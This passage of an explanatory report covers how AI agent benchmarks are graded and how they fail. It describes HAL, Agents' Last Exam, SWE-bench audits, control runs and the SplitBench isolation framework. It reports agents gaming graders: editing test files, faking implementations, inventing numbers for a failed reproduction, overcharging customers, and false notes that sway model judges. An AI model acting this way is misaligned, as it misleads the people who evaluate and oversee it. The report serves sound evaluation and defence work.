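HAL separates the harness, which runs the test, from the scaffold, the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent. A developer connects a scaffold by writing one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Each benchmark supplies its tasks, files and scoring code. The same scaffold can then run on different benchmarks with different models, so the AgentBeats team's complaint that fixed harnesses are tied to particular models does not apply to every harness. But HAL normally runs the agent's code itself, so a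 company that wants to keep its agent on a private server may still prefer A2A.

The harness gives each task its own container or virtual machine and passes the answer to the benchmark's scoring code. The tasks don't depend on one another, so hundreds can run at once. Running 1,000 twenty-minute tasks one after another would take two weeks, but 200 machines would finish them in five rounds, or 100 minutes.

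Running so many agents at once can exceed the limits that model providers set on requests per minute. If an agent's scaffold then neither retries the request nor reports the error, the harness receives no usable answer and marks the task as wrong. Kapoor and colleagues changed several scaffolds to prevent such silent failures. They also found that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so identical scripts could have tested two different models.

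The shared harness made it possible to compare settings across benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, giving a model more reasoning effort did not improve its accuracy. Most combinations ran only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

HAL has since grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks.

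### Why the HAL team also inspected the logs

A web benchmark may give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number. To find such differences, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour described in a rubric. They applied it to 2,184 logs from four benchmarks and found several things that the scores had not shown:

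- Agents booking flights sometimes paid with the wrong card. One charged a customer $2,010 although the budget was $1,000.
- In eight cases, a web agent came across the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. This wasn't always cheating, since in two of the three examples that the team describes, the agent carried on without using what it had found.
- Some agents that had to reproduce a study couldn't run its code and wrote in plausible numbers instead.
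- The official agent supplied with τ-bench, the airline benchmark, had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard them all.

The logs also showed how often problems in the test environment obstructed agents. On CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing studies, 40 per cent of failed runs met an obstacle such as a package that would not install, compared with 11 per cent of successful runs. Some of the failed agents might have failed anyway, but someone who saw only the score would blame the agent for every failure.

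People checked 116 of the runs that Docent had flagged and found that 87 to 100 per cent of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. Nobody measured how many cases the tool missed, because that would have meant reading long logs in full, so the true number of shortcuts is probably higher. A mistake by the model does limited damage in this arrangement. A false alarm takes up some of a person's reading time but doesn't change the agent's score.

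### How Agents' Last Exam scores professional work

Agents' Last Exam, published in June 2026, comes from a group at Berkeley that overlaps with the AgentBeats team. Dawn Song, a computer scientist there, worked on both projects and co-wrote the HAL paper. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, based on projects that professionals had already completed. In one task, an agent simulates how plastic flows into a mould, and in another it plans the path of a milling machine. The team has published 150 tasks and keeps the rest private so developers can't train agents on them.

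Each kind of task has a short program with three functions:

1. `load` declares the task description, the settings and the type of computer required. It changes nothing.
2. `start` prepares a virtual machine by copying in the files and opening the necessary software. The agent then has up to five hours to work.
3. `evaluate` collects the agent's files and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The virtual machine has four folders. The agent reads from `input`, uses the programs in `software` and can write only to `output`. The fourth folder, `reference`, holds the expert's results, and only the scoring code has access to it.

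Many tasks use gates like those in the PETSc benchmark, followed by a finer score. In the milling task, the score is zero if the tool would collide with anything. Otherwise, a program simulates the finished part and compares its surface with the expert's:

$$s = 0.70\,p_{0.3} + 0.30\,p_{2.0},$$

where $p_{0.3}$ and $p_{2.0}$ are the shares of measured points that lie within 0.3 and 2 millimetres of the correct surface. If these shares are 80 and 95 per cent, the part scores $0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845$.

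This weighted rubric needs no model because every criterion is a measurement. The paper reports that code alone scores 93.2 per cent of the published kinds of task, and that a model judge helps score the other 6.8 per cent. It gives no reliable figure for how many of these use rubrics, since the weights are often in separate scripts. One of its tables describes the whole benchmark as verified by "deterministic scripts", which is a slight exaggeration.

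The models used as judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions, and code adds up the answers. When an agent has to rebuild a computer game, for example, the judge looks at a screenshot to decide whether the map has the same layout as the original. The model has much less to decide than in PRBench, where it awards every point.

Scripted grading narrows the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues reject any task that can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks correct. An agent may have to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original, but it will never have to design a new one. High scores would therefore reveal little about how well an agent does work that has many good answers and is judged by taste.

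As another precaution, most of the team's scoring programs return zero if a reference file is missing. This prevents a faulty setup from inflating a score, but it makes the tester's error look like the agent's failure. A separate error code would distinguish the two.

### How an agent can pass by doing nothing

A grader can mistakenly accept work that should fail (a false pass) or reject work that should pass (a false failure).

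τ-bench supplies a striking example of false passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6.0 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed only 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

The do-nothing agent benefits from deliberately impossible tasks, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. The airline's database stays unchanged whether an agent looks up the booking and refuses, as it should, or never looks at the booking or answers the customer.

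Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing also distort other agents' scores. The airline test has 50 tasks, so 38 per cent is 19 tasks. Suppose another agent passes 30 tasks, a score of 60 per cent. If these include all 19 that require no action, it has solved only 11 of the other 31, or 35 per cent. A better script could check that the agent looked up the booking before refusing, and the benchmark could report the two groups of tasks separately.

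HAL used the original τ-bench, so its airline scores have the same weakness, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Other benchmarks have similar faults. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that in seven, a passing grade did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task.

### How correct work can fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, partly to prevent false failures. The tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. People reviewed the tasks and kept those that seemed sound.

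In February 2026, OpenAI decided that this improved version was no longer useful either. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6 per cent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The company also found that models had seen some of the problems during training.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which the auditors chose because they expected problems there. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of all 500. If a correct solution could pass those 82 only by happening to match the tests, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, so a better agent had little room to score higher.

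One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task's test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. If an agent writes an equivalent function under another name, the test file stops with an import error before checking what the code does. OpenAI's report includes this error message.

An agent that remembers the original repair from its training would use the right name and pass. Such tests therefore penalise independent solutions and reward memorised ones.

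OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and the company then audited it for grading faults too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own machines.

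### Testing the grader with known answers

A control run gives a grader an answer whose correct grade is known. The simplest pair of control runs uses a known good answer, which must pass, and an empty answer, which must fail.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran both controls on a set of software repair tasks before testing any agent on them. The reference repair passed on all 580 tasks that loaded. The empty answer passed on one task, which Nguyen removed. Later runs repeated 1,016 of these controls on other machines, and none gave a different result.

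Such checks take little effort and can find faults in well-known benchmarks. *Sandman* (2026) reports that the official tests for two Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted an empty answer. An empty-answer control would also have exposed the free passes in τ-bench. Known good answers can fail too. In one group of runs for *Done, But Still Working* (2026), the reference repair passed on only 430 of 451 tasks, and the researchers excluded the other 21 when they compared grades.

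A perfect result still leaves several kinds of fault undetected. The pylint task passes both controls because the reference repair uses the name the test requires and an empty answer lacks the function. To find this fault, the tester needs a correct solution that differs from the reference.

Partly correct work is also harder to judge than an empty answer. *AfterVibe* (2026) tested a set of checks on several versions of the same programs. The checks almost never passed code from before the change or code from an unrelated task. But when the researchers removed part of a correct solution, the checks still passed what was left 47 per cent of the time.

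*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports a larger comparison of automatically generated tests for 619 tasks. With the best settings, the tests rejected the faulty program and accepted the reference repair on 59.29 per cent of tasks. They also classified every sampled repair correctly as right or wrong on only 9.21 per cent of tasks. So only about one in six of the tests that passed the two simple controls also passed the harder check. Carefully written tests may do better, but 580 passes out of 580 don't prove that a grader will judge real submissions correctly.

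Nguyen points out another limit of the controls, which is that they test the grader but not the environment the agent works in. A saved reference repair won't reveal that the agent's command line has the wrong version of Python. It also won't reveal a provider's request limits, because a saved answer makes no calls to a model.

More controls can close some of these gaps. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) required every reference solution to score 1, and both the untouched program and a version with only a new comment to score 0. It also added harder cases, with alternative correct solutions for 35 tasks and attempts at cheating for 30, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

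### The same check for an evaluator agent

An evaluator agent needs controls for its orchestration as well as its grading. The tester can build simple stand-in agents that accept a task through A2A and return prepared files. Because these files then travel the same route as real submissions, a lost artifact or a badly set time limit can also show up. For the rainfall test, the controls could look like this:

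| What the stand-in agent returns | Correct outcome | Likely cause of a wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten correct totals and an expert's note | Full marks | Faulty reference list, rubric that is too strict, or lost file |
| COMPLETED with no files | Zero | Points awarded by default |
| An empty file and a note that reports ten saved totals | Zero for the totals | Judge relies on the note |
| Correct totals with the stations in another order | Full marks for the totals | Comparison depends on the layout |
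| Correct totals for a different month | Zero for the totals | Grader ignores this task's reference list |
| No reply | Timeout after twenty minutes | Fault in the polling or the time limit |

The expert has to calculate the totals from the raw readings, because totals copied from the reference list would repeat any error in it.

Known good answers often score surprisingly low when a model grades them against a rubric. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scored 500 reference repairs this way, and they averaged 0.814 out of 1. Only 11.8 per cent met every criterion, and 9.4 per cent scored below 0.5. The rubrics may have demanded things that the tasks didn't require, the repairs may have had real weaknesses, or the judge may have made mistakes. The scores don't show which of these happened, so somebody has to read the criteria that the repairs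 failed.

Another control is to change or remove the grader's reference answers. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) gave its grader reference answers from other tasks, and the grader passed nothing. Without any references, it passed at least 90 per cent of submissions, compared with 64 to 73 per cent under normal conditions. A sudden jump in pass rates is therefore a reason to check whether the reference files reached the grader.

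Human graders can also have controls. METR included the projects' original human-written repairs among the changes it gave maintainers to review, which shows how strictly the maintainers judged work that had already been accepted.

For an evaluator with fixed rules, such as the one in the logic test, one run of each control is usually enough. But if a model judge wrongly rejects a particular good answer one time in ten, a single control run has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. The tester would have to grade that answer 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rejection, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. With hundreds of tasks, it is more practical to run each control once or twice, estimate the overall error rate and repeat the grading only for tasks on which the judge has already made a mistake.

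## SplitBench: keeping the tested agent away from the grader

Control runs show whether a grader gives the right verdict on a prepared answer, but they don't show what happens when an agent interferes with the grading. A real agent may change the tests, the tools that run them or the files they read, and its score may then not reflect its work. This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example if the agent edits a project's tests to suit its own code. The risk is greatest in coding benchmarks, where the grader usually has to run what the agent wrote. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated audit that earned almost full marks on nine of ten widely used agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

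In November 2026 the team, from the University of Padua and UC San Diego, presented the SplitBench framework to address this problem. It applies privilege separation, a long-standing principle of computer security that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. SplitBench runs a task's tests in one place and checks the results in another.

### Who may read and write what

The tested agent works in its own container. When it stops, SplitBench copies out the files the agent changed, within directories and size limits that the task sets. SplitBench adds these files, the candidate solution, to a fresh copy of the task's original environment, called the Evaluation environment. There, a small program called the adapter runs the candidate on the test inputs and returns the results without grading them. The Oracle, a fixed script outside both containers, holds the expected answers and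 grades the results.

| Part | What it can read | What it can write |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | Public task materials and any websites the task allows | Files in its own container |
| Candidate and adapter | The test inputs for the current case | Results and output files |
| Oracle | The expected answers, and results that have passed a check of size and format | The test inputs to send, and the verdict |

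SplitBench assumes that the candidate may take over the whole Evaluation environment, including the adapter, so the expected answers never enter that environment. The environment has no network access, and SplitBench deletes it after each case. Everything about the grading can be public except the expected answers, unreleased test inputs, and the random seed that generates inputs for some tasks.

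### One task from submission to verdict

In one converted task, the agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that programs can select every second character of a text. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should give `"ace"`. The agent edits the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, and can test it on any expression.

When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the changed source files but not test files or compiled programs. It adds the source files to a fresh copy of the project and builds the interpreter once. The benchmark's 12 original tests contain 109 inputs, which SplitBench divides into four cases. Each case starts from its own copy of the interpreter, so one case cannot affect another.

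The Oracle sends the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` without its answer. The adapter runs it and returns the value. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format, and the Oracle compares the value with `"ace"`. The Oracle accepts only values, so a reply stating that the test passed would not count. In the original benchmark, one file held the inputs, the answers and the comparison, and it was in the same environment as the agent's code.

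The candidate passes if it gets all four cases right. A crash or timeout in the Evaluation environment counts as a failure, because the candidate controls what happens there. If the container software itself fails, the attempt gets no verdict.

Some tasks don't require the grader to run anything. In a chess task, the agent writes the winning moves to a file, and the Oracle reads it. The Oracle could grade the rainfall totals the same way.

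### Results on two converted benchmarks

The team tried to convert all 202 tasks in two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Datacurve's DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. It succeeded with 68 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 112 of 113 DeepSWE tasks. Of the 22 failures, 14 didn't fit the design because, for example, they required a running program as the result or set a speed target. The other eight had practical problems, such as a reference solution that failed the benchmark's own tests.

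AI agents converted the tasks. The median conversion cost about $10 and took just under two hours. Other agents reviewed the work and found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67.

The reference solutions for all 180 tasks passed both the original grader and SplitBench. To test more varied work, Houlamy and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then ran both graders on the files from each attempt. The verdicts agreed in 98.7 per cent of 1,374 comparisons. Nearly three quarters of the attempts passed, so this level of agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.97. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added faulty tests. In five others, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes.

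The 98.7 per cent figure excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower it only to 98.2 per cent.

The agents worked for about as long under SplitBench as under the original setup, with medians of 157 and 152 seconds for Sonnet and 280 and 279 for GPT. These times don't include grading, which probably takes longer under SplitBench because every case needs its own environment.

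The team also tested each conversion with attacks written for that task, 429 in all. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how vulnerable those graders were. SplitBench accepted none, but that result is less informative because the team included a conversion only if it rejected its attacks.

A separate test was harder. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the grading code as well, but never with the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The others ended as follows:

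| Outcome | Description only | With grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with published answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

If this attacker could pass by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench in one per cent of attempts, the chance of seeing no such pass in 307 attempts would be $0.99^{307} \approx 0.046$. A different attacker might still find a flaw, and the instructions ruled out attacks on the containers and network controls.

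Most of the passes came from tests that SplitBench took from existing benchmarks. In one task, the agent must report the number of tokens in a dataset, but the test accepts any file that contains the right number anywhere. Such weak tests let attacks pass on 29 of the 68 Terminal-Bench tasks but only 5 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, so resistance to attack depends heavily on the quality of the original benchmark.

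The team ran the same attacker against the original graders, but safeguards interrupted most attempts. Of the 96 attempts it completed, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

### What the Oracle cannot judge

SplitBench judges a solution only by what it does. In one case, the agent was supposed to add a set of statistical functions to a software library, but it faked the implementation by passing the calculations to another library that already had them. The Oracle accepted the solution because the values were right. SplitBench records the agent's model requests, where a person could find such shortcuts, but the record doesn't affect the verdict.

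Hiding the tests also helps less when a benchmark is public. The tests for both converted benchmarks are online, so an agent may know the answers from its training or find them on a website that the task allows. For the ABS task, it could store the 109 published answers in a table. Only unpublished test inputs would prevent this, because the agent would have the answers even if they were kept out of the Evaluation environment.

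Speed targets don't fit SplitBench because the candidate may control the environment where its speed is measured, so the PETSc benchmark's speed score would be hard to convert.

The team also made an exception for regression tests, which check that a program's existing features still work. A DeepSWE task can have thousands of them. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the results of these tests as the original test software reports them. A candidate could therefore falsify those results, but the candidate would still have to return the right values for the new feature.

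### Three degrees of separation

Graders can be separated from the tested agent to different degrees, and each arrangement leaves something that the tester has to trust:

| Where grading happens | Example | What the tester still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's container, after the work ends | PRBench | Everything the agent left there, including programs and settings |
| In a fresh container | DeepSWE's original grader | The copied files, and results reported from where the agent's code runs |
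| Outside, by a judge that sees only outputs | SplitBench | The secrecy of the answers and the quality of the tests |

All three also depend on the container software, because an agent that broke out of its container might reach the grader.

Grading in the agent's container at least keeps the answers from the agent while it works. *Claw-Eval* (2026) also brings in its grading files only after the agent has stopped. It adds logs from the services the agent used, so the grader has evidence besides the agent's own account.

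Grading in a fresh container excludes anything the agent left outside the copied files. Harbor (2026), the framework that both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE use, introduced this option in May. However, the grader can then check only the copied files, not programs that are still running.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the benefit of a fresh container on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 tried to pass the tasks without doing the work. It succeeded in 69.9 per cent of attempts with the original setup and 30.1 per cent with a fresh container. But when it could read the grading code, the fresh container lowered its success rate only from 99.3 to 96.1 per cent. Repeated automatic repairs to the tests and to the list of copied files lowered it further, to 63.1 per cent.

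The comparable figure for SplitBench is 25 per cent. The whole difference can't be attributed to the Oracle, because the two studies used different attackers and SplitBench's figure includes the DeepSWE tasks, which have stronger tests.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied which weaknesses isolation can remove. For four of the seven kinds of weakness, including exposed answers, a separate grading environment blocked the known ways of exploiting them in 82 to 95 per cent of the affected tasks. No form of isolation helped when a grader counted its own errors as passes or when its criteria were too weak.

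An evaluator agent can use the strongest of these arrangements without SplitBench if the tested agent returns data instead of code. In the logic test, the evaluator receives a label through A2A and compares it with the reference on its own side, so it never has to run anything the tested agent wrote.

### Influence through submitted text

The Oracle compares values, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. But a model grader may read the tested agent's notes, the comments in its code and its account of what it did. Moving the grader to another container doesn't change this text.

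*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured the effect on 800 records of web agents' work. The researchers rewrote the agents' stated reasoning and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. When the new text described progress that the agent hadn't made, GPT-4o's rate of false passes rose by 27 percentage points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase to 18 points.

Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist some of this influence. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on wrong answers with an added note saying they were correct. The note reversed at most 2.3 per cent of the correct verdicts by Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but 77.3 per cent of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Less obvious cues still worked on the stronger judges, with fake citations changing about 30 per cent of their verdicts.

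Agent judges can check such claims, but they don't always act on what they find. The false expert's note Brown and colleagues gave their judges had about half as much effect in the work record, where a tested agent could have written it, as in the judge's instructions. For one judge, a one-line warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18 to 5 per cent. The warning also made the judge less likely to correct its mistakes when the note was right. The researchers wrote these notes themselves, so the results don't show how often tested agents write anything similar.

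A tester can measure this influence by grading the same saved work both with and without the agent's commentary. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the grader regrades identical material, the commentary is affecting the score. This won't work for the note in the rainfall test, because the note is part of the required work. For that test, the evaluator should check each factual claim in the note against the readings and the totals file before the model scores it.
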